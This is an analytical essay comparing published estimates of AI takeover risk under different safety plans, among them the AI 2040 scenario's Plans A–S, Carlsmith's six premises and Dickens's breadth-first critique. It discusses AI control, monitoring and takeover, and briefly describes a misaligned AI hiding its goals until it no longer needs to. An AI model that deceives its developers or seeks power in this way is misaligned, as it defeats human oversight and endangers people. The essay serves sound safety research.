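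Rohin thought a really well-selected group of ten might achieve something, but that ten randomly chosen safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. Someone who replied conceded that at least some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than is usual in the field. They would also have to stay. One commenter, who had spoken to many people who left AI companies they considered too careless, said most had found working there very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere.

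Another reader listed ways the company could shut the ten out even if their measures took few resources. It might keep teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because they cause trouble. Once AI had automated most of the work, the company might also move its most dangerous project to a small trusted group that didn't include the ten.

Shlegeris's claim could still be true despite these objections, but they make it much more conditional. Suppose the ten people would cut their company's takeover risk from 30% to 15% if it kept their measures in place. If the chance of that is only one in three, and the risk otherwise stays at 30%, the expected reduction is 5 percentage points instead of 15. Shlegeris's case for having such people inside every major company may still hold, since he was comparing ten people with none. But nobody in the discussion estimated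 how likely a company was to keep their measures, so "substantially" can't be turned into a number.

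## What takeover risk do authors now attach to each level of effort?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published takeover risk estimates of the kind that Hobbhahn and Shlegeris had left out of their early 2025 plans. Its scenario *AI 2040* is mainly about a joint slowdown by the United States and China, called Plan A. It also sketches the alternatives open to the story's president in 2029, called Plans B, C, D and S. Eli Lifland, one of its six authors, compared the plans in a supplement and estimated the chance of avoiding takeover under each except Plan S.

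Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, relays Lifland's estimates and several from Lifland's co-authors. Hamamoto writes for a Japanese company that sells AI consulting, and he used AI to help produce the article. His first version contained mistakes, such as giving 42% as Plan A's chance of success, when it was Lifland's chance of a "great future" if governments attempt the plan. The corrected figures at least fit Segerie's report that Greenblatt now puts takeover risk at about 19% under Plan A and about 45% under Plan D.

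### From a race to a shutdown

Plan D roughly continues the present race. Companies automate their own research and go at nearly full speed, while spending at least 1% of their resources on safety. (If they spend less, Lifland calls it Plan E.) Segerie describes perhaps ten people inside each company trying to get safety measures in place, the situation Shlegeris wrote about in *Ten people on the inside*.

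In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead by slowing down for at least a month to work on safety, though no law requires it to. In the scenario's version, the president first seeks an agreement with China for a year, but the talks fail because the US won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company then pauses reluctantly and briefly. As competitors catch up, the companies tell the president that they can put 20% of their computing power into safety research and still move comfortably faster than China.

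Lifland separates this from a slightly more ambitious plan, C+, in which a government uses regulation to slow its own companies by at least two months, and perhaps export controls to hold back others. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tentatively proposed some rules of this kind. A government could reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can see, or let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later, so a government might reach Plan A through C+.

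In Plan B, the US government merges the main American AI projects into one under the president's control, sabotages China's, and spends the extra time on safety. The sabotage might be limited to cyberattacks and supply chain disruption, or it might include physical attacks, which would gain more time. The authors think a well-run Plan B might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C, but they fear it would lead to war. They also worry that politicians would like the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

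Plan A begins with the American and Chinese governments, and most other countries join within a year. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each side inspects the other's facilities, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Research resumes in 2030 under rules that make nearly all of it public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability until it reaches the level of the best human experts in about 2035. They stop there and use enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.

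Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that people don't need to trust the AIs at this stage, because the AIs run in data centres they can't easily escape from and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. People first try to make the AIs trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research, and hand over real authority only when they are very sure of the results. In the scenario, this handover happens around 2040. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment by then.

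Plan S is a shutdown in which governments stop progress at the frontier for at least a few years. In the story, they also ban research into better algorithms. People can still use existing models. By the end of 2030, the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power and every factory that makes advanced chips, and progress is at least ten times slower. The authors are less definite about what people should do with the time. One of them told readers he had kept the sketches of Plans B and S short and left their endings ambiguous.

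Lifland mainly measures time from the first AI that can automate coding to the first capable of taking over. Hamamoto gives his median for each plan, assuming somebody attempts it from early 2029. The medians cover both good and bad attempts. In the table below, each takeover risk is 100% minus the chance Lifland gives of avoiding takeover, and the last column gives the range across five of the authors.

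| Plan | Who has to act | Time from automated coding to AI capable of takeover | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D: race | Nobody beyond those already working on safety | About 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |
| C: spend the lead | The leading company | About 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| C+: domestic regulation | One government and its companies | About 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
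| B: sabotage | The US government, against China | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical) | 50% | 8–15% |
| A: verified slowdown | The US and China, then most other countries | About 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| S: shutdown | The US and China, then most other countries | Not estimated | Not estimated | Counted under "other" |

Plan C lasts 1.1 years, only about five weeks longer than Plan D, so most of the difference between Lifland's risk estimates for the two plans must come from how the leading company behaves during the year. Plan A is about six times as long as Plan D, but Lifland expects it to include 5,000 times as much safety work, with a million researcher-years compared with about 200. Plan A also uses 200,000 times as much computing power for safety.

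### Who says what, and about which outcome

The other authors' figures are patchier. Most of the individual estimates that Hamamoto relays are for Plan C as the scenario tells it.

| Author | Plan A | Plan C, as told in the scenario | Plan D | Outcome as worded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 19% | About 20% | About 45% | "Takeover risk" for A and D (Segerie's words), "misaligned takeover" for C |
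| Lifland | 28% | About 50% | 75% | "Misaligned takeover", or the chance of avoiding it |
| Halstead | Not given by name | About a third | Not given | "Misaligned takeover" |
| Dean | Not given by name | About 50% | Not given by name | "Misaligned takeover" |
| Larsen | Not given by name | About 70% | Not given by name | "Misaligned takeover" |
| Kokotajlo | About 15% | About 70% | 90% | "Total catastrophe" for A, "misaligned takeover" for C and D |

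"Misaligned takeover" means roughly the same thing as AI takeover. It doesn't cover a company head or president using obedient AI to seize power, which the authors consider a serious danger in its own right. Partly for this reason, a low takeover risk doesn't mean that things will go well. Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future. The difference, about 30%, is the chance he gives to futures where AI doesn't take over but that he wouldn't call great.

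The authors agree much more about takeover risk under Plan A, where Hamamoto reports individual estimates of 19% to 30%, than under Plan D, where the estimates range from 45% to 90%. People who disagree about how hard alignment is will disagree a lot about what can happen in one rushed year. They may disagree less about six years with vastly more research, because the main worries then are that governments will break the deal or carry it out badly. Hamamoto quotes only Lifland's estimates for Plans B and C+.

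Kokotajlo's 15% risk of total catastrophe under Plan A comes from the interview, where he compared even that plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. His figure is below the 19–30% range for takeover alone, though the risk of total catastrophe would normally be at least as high as the risk of takeover. He may have meant something narrower, such as extinction, or been thinking of Plan A done well. The interview's summary doesn't define the term, so his 15% isn't directly comparable with his 90% for Plan D.

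The group's best-known estimate is a 10–30% chance that misaligned AI literally kills everyone. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) attributes this range to the group's members, and ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* gives the same range. Neither article ties it to a plan, so it looks like an overall estimate.

At least some of the authors must think takeover is likelier than that. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30% chance and thinks takeover would follow in 90% of those cases, which adds 27 percentage points to his overall estimate. Plan C adds at least another 7, if he applies his 70% takeover risk to the plan generally and gives it a chance no lower than any other author does. Together, these exceed the top of the group's range for extinction before counting Plans A, B, C+ and S. So unless his own extinction estimate is outside that range, he must think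 people would survive some takeovers. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance and a 45% takeover risk, which adds about 13 points to his estimate.

All five authors who estimated the chance of each plan consider Plan D the most likely. Larsen puts its chance as high as 50%, and Lifland puts it at 25%. The interview's estimate for Plan A, or something like it, is 5–20%, a little above Hamamoto's range. The low takeover risk under Plan A therefore applies to a scenario the authors don't expect.

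### Plan C and the minimal plans

Most minimal safety plans roughly match Plan C. Karnofsky and Shlegeris both planned for Magma, a company that could use its lead to work on safety, so Shlegeris's 10–20% residual risk is best compared with the Plan C figures, of which only Greenblatt's is close. Hobbhahn's plan allows at most three months' delay, which makes it a Plan C at most. If the company did everything he asked for without slowing down, it would be in Plan D by Lifland's definition, although in a much better version than most. Herd's methods need few resources and don't depend on anyone slowing down for long, so they could help in either plan.

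The four levels of care that Shlegeris described in January 2025 roughly follow the same scale. His rushed reasonable developer fits Plan C, and his rushed unreasonable developer fits Plan D. His "safety case" regime would probably need something like Plan A, since he doubted that companies could keep to that standard while competing.

Kokotajlo once asked a room of about a hundred people, around 40 of whom worked for leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. According to Qubit, the typical answers were about three months and a third of that lead. This gives a slowdown of about one month, the shortest that still counts as Plan C. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but it suggests that many people close to the industry expect something on the border between Plans C and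 D.

Greenblatt and Larsen's alignment roadmap, another supplement to *AI 2040*, describes what a company should do in Plan C. They call the roadmap a very rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will make large sacrifices to lower the risk, such as slowing down for several months. The leaders are still inclined to press on and accept a large chance of takeover for a better chance of winning. The plan would also suit a government that does all it can to lower the risk without sabotaging China or losing to it.

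The company would use most of its lead on a single pause, starting when its AI is capable enough to take over safety research. During the pause, it would try to make that AI trustworthy enough for the handoff. It would keep a little of its lead so that the AI didn't have to race as soon as it was in charge.

Greenblatt and Larsen are advising a responsible company leader, yet they write that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the plan. They also expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

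The warning fits Larsen's estimate of about 70% for Plan C, but is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's 20%. For takeover to be the most likely outcome at 20%, the other 80% would have to be split among at least four outcomes, none more likely than takeover. Greenblatt's 20% is also almost the same as his estimate for Plan A, which would mean that an international agreement barely lowers the risk.

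He probably gave the two figures on different assumptions. His 20% is for Plan C as it happens in the story, whereas estimates in the comparison of plans also cover attempts that go worse. Lifland's figures differ in the same direction, at about 50% for the story and 60% for Plan C in general. The story's chapter on Plan D also mentions an unnamed author who puts the risk closer to 40%. If this is Greenblatt, that is again slightly below his general figure of 45%. His general estimate for Plan C may therefore be well above 20%, but only he could give the figure.

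### Slowing down or shutting down

One of the authors told a reader that they had included Plan S because it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". They think one clear advantage is that a simple ban is harder for well-meaning regulators to get wrong. They prefer Plan A mainly because they expect any deal to break down eventually. They think even a good shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race. Researchers would also have made less progress on alignment by then, because they wouldn't have had more capable AI to study or to help them.

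Alexander compares this with arms control. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades but ran out in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. He also gives two technical reasons to finish the work within a decade or two. The authors estimate that about 1.5% of existing chips would escape the inspectors, and that a country using these in secret could gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so people may eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns, and nobody could then check for cheating. Both problems would affect a shutdown as well as a slowdown, but only the slowdown is meant to end before they become serious.

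In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader asked why governments with so much political will couldn't destroy the chip factories and many of the existing chips. The reader thought that if the deal then failed, rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years. That would leave time to revive the deal, and the reader thought the world might also have become more peaceful by then, as Europe has over the past century. An author replied that this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little in Plan A because everyone has plenty of computing power, might give its owner a great advantage after a shutdown.

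The reader thought the opposite was more likely. In Plan A, a secret AI could try to take over part of a vast existing network of data centres, robots and drones, whereas after a shutdown it would have to build its own, and somebody would notice. The reader also understood that most chips break after about five years, so a hidden project would need new ones from somewhere. The author didn't think the answer was obvious.

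Tom Davidson makes a related objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, software progress stops in about 2030, but the world keeps building data centres. By 2033 it has about 100 times as much computing power as before, and by 2040 about 10,000 times as much. If the deal then breaks down, AI could improve far faster than it would have without a deal.

Plan A would make the new computing power easy to destroy. China would build its data centres in Canada and the US would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could expect to lose them if it broke the agreement. If this worked, a failed Plan A would leave the world roughly where it started, with more alignment research done. If it didn't, Plan A could fail more dangerously than a shutdown, and the case for preferring it would be much weaker. *AI 2040* works out Plan A in far more detail than any other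 option. The day after its release, Larsen (2026) called in *Plan A* for equally concrete scenarios of competing plans.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, doubts that Plan A would work as written. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him as saying that people who use AI to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He expects an honest investigation to find that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like current methods, and thinks people are unlikely to listen.

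Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. Attempting it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks has a chance of working. He could imagine humanity surviving this way if people were especially competent and lucky. He gives no probabilities. But if he is right, much of any safety Plan A offers comes from cases in which governments abandon it for a shutdown, so estimates of its takeover risk depend on whether forecasters count those cases as Plan A.

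## How did the authors arrive at their numbers?

The authors mostly made informed guesses. A forecaster can estimate the probability of AI takeover by putting one number on the whole question, putting a separate number on each of several scenarios, or breaking the question into steps and multiplying their probabilities. As far as the authors have explained their figures, none came from multiplying. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a safety plan can give a badly wrong answer, but readers will be tempted to do it because a plan is a list of things that have to go right.

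### One number for the whole question

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded around the middle of 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt began by discussing p(doom). Greenblatt said the answer depended on the definition and gave estimates for two. He put misaligned AI takeover at about 35% overall, and the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong as AI develops at about 50%. The 50% includes the 35%, along with cases such as people using AI to seize power and then doing very bad things with it. It excludes cases where the AI or people who take over turn out to be fairly reasonable.

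This leaves about 15 percentage points for catastrophes without an AI takeover, or somewhat more if part of the 35% covers takeovers that end tolerably. Greenblatt was careful about what each figure covers, but he didn't explain in his answer why he chose 35% over, say, 20%.

Shlegeris's 10–20% and Herd's roughly 50% are the same kind of judgement. Both described ways their plans might fail without saying how much risk each failure would add. Karnofsky came closest to breaking the question into parts. He judged three possible obstacles to alignment separately but never combined those judgements.

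A direct judgement can account for things that are hard to list, but other people can't tell which beliefs it depends on. If someone convinced Shlegeris that no staged opportunity to seize power would ever fool a capable AI, his estimate should presumably rise, but nobody else could say whether to 15–25% or to 60%.

### One number for each scenario

*AI 2040* gives its authors' separate judgments of the risk under each plan. The AI Futures Project wanted to work out events step by step rather than rely on abstractions such as doom or utopia, and much of its published reasoning is in that step-by-step account. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario also has over a dozen supplements on how Plan A would work.

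Details like these help readers judge whether an agreement would hold and how much time it would gain, but estimating takeover risk also requires a view about how hard alignment is. The 5,000-fold increase in work that Lifland expects under Plan A should be plenty if solving alignment takes 1,000 times the work done in Plan D, but could still leave most of the risk in place if it takes 100,000 times as much.

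All six authors judged the same Plan C scenario, but their estimates ranged from about 20% to about 70%. The scenario specifies what people will do, so the authors don't disagree about that, but they still disagree about whether it will be enough.

Kokotajlo gave his reasons in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thought a few months would probably not be enough to solve alignment. Most things take longer than three months, he said, and a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the failure and fix it. He also expected several changes of method on the way to superintelligence, each with its own training runs, and thought developers would probably have to stop and reassess more than once. Safety measures also take time and money, and he thought it was probably impossible to build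 an aligned superintelligence at full speed.

A simple calculation illustrates the part about repeated stops. If developers had to get past five points where a hidden failure could be fatal, and had a 90% chance of catching it each time, they would get past all five only 59% of the time. Kokotajlo didn't do this calculation, and the 90% is invented.

He was more hopeful about Plan A because AIs would do the research. He doubted that humans could solve alignment in a decade without AI help, but he found it plausible that a billion honest AIs, as good as human researchers and thinking 100 times as fast, could do it in a few years. This explains why he thinks Plan A is much safer than a race, but not why he puts the remaining risk of total catastrophe at 15% rather than 5% or 30%.

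Anyone who gives a risk for each scenario can at least check those risks against their overall estimate. Greenblatt gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening and a 45% risk of catastrophe, so it contributes about 13 percentage points to his total. For that total to be the 35% he gave in the podcast, the risk across the other scenarios would have to average about 31%. That is between his figures for Plan A (19%) and Plan D, so his estimates fit together reasonably well, although he gave them about a year apart.

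### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known AI risk estimate made by multiplying probabilities is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which isn't a safety plan. Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that people didn't mean them to have. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. He deliberately left aside what anyone could do to lower the risk.

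Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises. He gave each one a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how it could gain and keep power | 65% | 65% |
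| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
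| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The probabilities of the first five premises multiply to 5.4%, which is the closest figure in his report to a takeover estimate, because the sixth premise concerns only how bad a takeover would be.

The two premises at 40%, the third and fifth, lower the total most. On the third, he expected it to be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it meets, and he was much less sure how difficult that would be. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems before deployment, unless the AI actively deceived its developers. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is very far from all of humanity losing power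 to AI. Still, he thought a world that had let things get that far would be in serious trouble, and he wasn't confident that it would recover.

Readers who disagree with one of Carlsmith's figures can replace it, as he encouraged them to do with the first. Minimal plans assume that powerful AI arrives soon, which would put the first premise close to 100%. If the other figures stay the same, the result rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. This still isn't an estimate for short timelines, because his other figures also cover worlds in which such AI arrives in the 2060s, after decades of alignment research.

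Carlsmith didn't want anyone to rely heavily on the 5%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. A catastrophe could also happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore treated the product as a lower bound and thought he would probably add a percentage point or two.

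In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities he had changed. Small increases would have been enough, since raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% would have brought the total to 10%.

### The reviewer who got 0.4%

One reviewer of the report gave his own probability for each step, and they multiplied to 0.4%. He was a little surprised, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have pushed his answer down, even if the argument needs all of them, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to this explanation.

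The two figures differ by about a factor of five, but it doesn't take large errors to produce that difference. If the right answer to each of six questions is 52%, the answers multiply to 2%. Someone who answers 40% each time, 12 points too low, gets 0.4%, about a fifth of the right result. (These numbers are examples, not the reviewer's actual answers.)

People may well give estimates that are too low at every step because they underrate the links between premises. To answer the fifth question properly, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which the first four premises are true. In that world, companies have deployed dangerous AI despite earlier warnings, and it has done over a trillion dollars of damage. This is strong evidence that people are handling the problem badly, so the chance that things get even worse should be higher than it looks from today. A forecaster can easily accept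 the earlier premises but answer without considering what they imply about that world.

Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. In a careless world, each of two bad events has a 90% chance of happening, and in a careful one each has a 10% chance. Overall, each event has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who treats them as independent will multiply 50% by 50% and put the chance of both at 25%. The right answer is 41%, because if the first event happens, the world is probably careless, and the chance of the second rises to 82%.

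Forecasters may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can give a ten-step argument at most 35%, even if every step is practically guaranteed.

The other possibility is that 0.4% was about right and the couple of percent was too high. An AI takeover is easy to picture as a single event, and someone who judges it as a whole may forget how many separate things have to happen first. Carlsmith warned that forecasting the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can hide this. He also had two more general reasons to suspect he was too worried. The argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future were generally wrong. He also discussed it mostly with his friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about AI.

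We can't tell from the reviewer's two numbers which explanation is right, and both could be partly true. One way to check for bias is to divide the same question differently and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith tried this with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This shorter version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every case in the longer version and a few more. It should therefore have come out slightly higher than the 5.1% he got from his original six premises, not lower, but he considered such small differences to be noise. He also doubted that the check did much to rule out bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

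### Plans that need everything to go right

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps towards a catastrophe, so any tendency to underestimate the product made the risk look smaller. With a safety plan, people usually list the steps towards success, so the same tendency makes the risk look larger. Two equally well-informed people may therefore reach different estimates because one lists what an AI would need in order to take over and the other lists what people would need in order to stop it.

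A plan with many necessary steps can still be fragile, however. Dickens, in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, makes this argument about Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading AI company. He lists eight conditions that it depends on:

- AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
- Once stronger capabilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to handle them.
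- Google or somebody else can tell which level of capability is dangerous.
- Tests can bring out dangerous capabilities if a model has them.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or its misalignment is easy enough to spot, or it doesn't need to be aligned.
- Google spends enough of its computing power on alignment when it could do something more profitable.
- An AI useful enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity's existence.
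- Alignment is the sort of problem that AI short of superintelligence can solve.

Dickens says that the plan fails if any of these eight assumptions is false. He gives no probabilities, but if each had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all eight were true would be only 43%. AI wouldn't necessarily take over in the other 57% of cases, because people may sometimes survive a plan that didn't work. For instance, Google might misjudge which capabilities are dangerous but find that its AI was harmless anyway.

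Dickens would prefer plans with several routes to success, where a second measure works even if the condition for the first is false, and a third works if both conditions are false. The fifth item on his list already has this form, because any one of three things is enough. Google's plan also includes a second line of defence, meant to limit the harm if the model is misaligned.

Suppose a plan has three parts, each with an independent 70% chance of working. If the plan needs all three, it works 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. If any one is enough, the plan fails only when all three fail, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so it works about 97% of the time.

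The 97% is probably too high for any real plan, because the parts often fail for the same reason. A company might be too rushed to do any of them properly, or its AI might be capable enough to see through all of them. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a shared problem that defeats all three parts. If each part still works 70% of the time overall, it must work 87.5% of the time when the problem doesn't arise. The chance that at least one part works is then about 80%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the shared problem, so adding a fourth part with the same weakness would hardly help.

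When a plan needs every part to work, shared causes instead raise its chance of success. With the same numbers, the chance that all three parts work rises from 34% to about 54%, because failures that happen together spoil fewer attempts than independent failures do. If the three parts always succeeded or failed together, both kinds of plan would work 70% of the time.

Minimal plans contain some steps that must all succeed and some backups, where one success is enough. Hobbhahn's two minimum requirements are secure model weights and a first research AI that isn't successfully scheming. If each had an independent 70% chance of being met, the company would meet both only 49% of the time. But he also wanted control as a backup for reading the model's reasoning. If each of these worked 70% of the time and their failures were unrelated, at least one would work 91% of the time. Their failures are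 partly unrelated, because control doesn't assume that the model writes down what it is really thinking. But the same company has to carry out both, with the same staff and under the same pressure to move fast, so both could fail together.

In an online discussion of Plan A, a defender suggested to a sceptic that they must disagree about at least one of two claims. The first was that, with a slowdown and open research, people could control AI systems up to about the level of top human experts. The second was that they would then solve alignment adequately within a couple of years. If each claim had an 85% chance of being true, there would be a 72% chance that both were. Lifland gives the same chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A, though he may not have reasoned this way. The second claim isn't strictly necessary, since Plan A lets governments continue the pause if alignment takes longer.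 But they can only do this while the agreement lasts, so a breakdown between the US and China could rule out both solving alignment on schedule and extending the pause.

Dickens thinks a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher is the broadest plan published so far, because it covers how to reach a good outcome in each of four possible futures. On his reading, their preferred strategy, "Off Switch and Halt", depends on the fewest conditions and has several ways to succeed. He adds in a footnote that the odds of meeting all the conditions matter more than their number, since a plan that needs one thing with a 20% chance is worse than a plan that needs three things with a 70% chance each. That caution is fair for a shutdown, which is simple to describe but might depend on one very unlikely agreement.

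A commenter on the post suggested collecting measures that take few resources and don't interfere with each other, even if each is unlikely to do much, such as adding stories about well-behaved AI systems to the text that companies use for training. Ten measures that each had an independent 5% chance of preventing a takeover would together have about a 40% chance. The combined chance would be lower if the measures all relied on the same few companies to adopt them.

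## How much risk reduction do the authors claim, and does it follow from their numbers?

Greenblatt makes the clearest claim about how much a better plan would lower the risk. According to Segerie, Greenblatt puts takeover risk at about 45% under Plan D, the race, and about 19% under Plan A, the verified slowdown. The difference is 26 percentage points, or 58% of the Plan D risk. Greenblatt used to put the risk under Plan A at about 7%, which made the difference 38 points, or 84%.

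Lifland and Kokotajlo expect a larger reduction in percentage points because they think Plan D is much worse. If Kokotajlo's takeover estimate for Plan A is within the 19–30% range that Hamamoto reports, he expects a reduction of 60 to 71 points.

| Author | Step | Takeover risk | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, earlier | D to A | 45% to 7% | 38 | 84% |
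| Greenblatt, July 2026 | D to A | 45% to 19% | 26 | 58% |
| Lifland | D to A | 75% to 28% | 47 | 63% |
| Kokotajlo | D to A | 90% to 19–30% | 60–71 | 67–79% |
| Lifland | D to C | 75% to 60% | 15 | 20% |

All three authors think Plan A would remove more than half of the danger from the race.

By Lifland's figures, moving from Plan D to Plan C, which most minimal plans resemble, reduces risk by 15 points, about a third of the total reduction. The next two steps, to domestic regulation and then to sabotage, reduce it by only five points each. The last step, from Plan B to Plan A, reduces it by 22.

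In 2023, Shlegeris estimated the risk under his own plan at 10–20%. Reaching his goal of a 1% overall risk would mean cutting that by 90% to 95%. Even Greenblatt's earlier estimate for Plan A was seven times that goal. The cut needed in practice would probably be larger, since the 1% also has to cover the risk from companies that ignore the plan.

### What a change in the odds is worth

Nobody gets to choose a plan for the whole world. A campaigner may be able to make a good plan slightly more likely, and a researcher may be able to make a likely plan slightly less dangerous. To compare the two, a forecaster can extend the sum for overall risk from one plan to all of them:

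overall risk = the sum, over all plans, of (chance that the plan happens × takeover risk if it does)

The chances have to add up to 100%. The 45% and 19% in the example below are Greenblatt's, but the chances of the plans and the 35% are invented.

| Plan | Chance (invented) | Takeover risk | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 60% | 45% | 27.0 points |
| A | 10% | 19% | 1.9 points |
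| Everything else | 30% | 35% (invented) | 10.5 points |
| Total | 100% | | 39.4% |

If a political campaign moves five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, D's probability falls to 55% and A's rises to 15%. The risk is 45% under Plan D and 19% under Plan A, so the overall risk falls by 0.05 × 26, or 1.3 points, to 38.1%.

Now suppose the campaign never happens, but researchers develop cheap safety measures that companies adopt even while racing. These cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 43%. Since Plan D has a 60% chance, the overall risk falls by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2 percentage points, to 38.2%.

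The two efforts reduce risk by almost the same amount, although one makes a treaty 50% more likely and the other reduces the danger from the race by less than 5%. The basic case for minimal plans is that a small improvement matters a lot if it applies to the most likely future.

The comparison depends heavily on the probability of Plan D, and 60% is higher than any of the *AI 2040* authors gives it. With Greenblatt's figure of 28%, the cheap measures would lower the overall risk by only about 0.6 points. A campaign could match that by moving just over two points of probability from D to A. But good monitoring or security would probably help under other plans too. If the same measures also took two points off the risk in the "everything else" row, they would lower the overall risk by another 0.6 points.

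The value of the campaign depends on how much the risk differs between the plans. With Greenblatt's earlier 7% for Plan A, moving five points of probability to that plan would have lowered the overall risk by 1.9 points. The reduction is about a third smaller with his revised estimate, at 1.3 points, and would be about 2.4 points with Lifland's figures. A campaign can also make the race more likely, which cheap measures usually can't. If it has a 60% chance of moving five points towards Plan A and a 40% chance of moving five points away from it, the expected reduction falls from 1.3 points to about 0.3.

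The authors' estimates of Plan A's chances aren't very stable either. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, mentions that Kokotajlo has already changed his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The authors' range is 3–15%. If Plan A's chance rose from 3% to 15% and Plan D's fell by the same amount, the overall risk would fall by about 3.1 points on Greenblatt's figures, more than either effort in the example achieves.

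The formula leaves out the effort each option takes. If it takes ten people to develop the cheap measures and a thousand to run a campaign that shifts the probability by five points, the measures are a much better use of people, and if the numbers are reversed, the campaign is. None of the authors has estimated these numbers.

### Segerie's case for political will

Segerie uses Greenblatt's figures to argue that political will is now the main bottleneck. He attributed most of the original 38-point fall in risk to political will, which would lower risk both directly and by giving companies time to apply technical safety work. Segerie still thinks the direction holds after Greenblatt's update, and says the exact numbers were never his main point.

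He also concedes that he published quickly and expects some of his claims not to survive further thought. He doesn't want research to stop, and he admits that aligning superintelligence might be so hard that even Plan A fails, though he sees this as one more reason to want political will. He also points out that governments don't have to jump straight from Plan D to Plan A, because each step helps.

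By Lifland's figures, moving five points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would lower the overall risk by about 0.8 points, moving them to domestic regulation would lower it by 1 point, and moving them to Plan A by about 2.4. A campaign for Plan A is therefore a better choice than one for Plan C, unless making Plan A more likely is at least three times as hard. It might well be, since Plan C requires one company to slow down for a month or so, while Plan A requires two rival governments to agree.

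To show that political will is the bottleneck, Segerie also has to show that additional people would achieve more working on it than working elsewhere. His main evidence is how few people do this work. He cites an advocacy group's estimate that US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he would like at least one advocate per researcher, perhaps three. He says his small think tank is repeatedly the first group to raise loss of control with major institutions. With so few people in the field, early efforts may achieve a lot.

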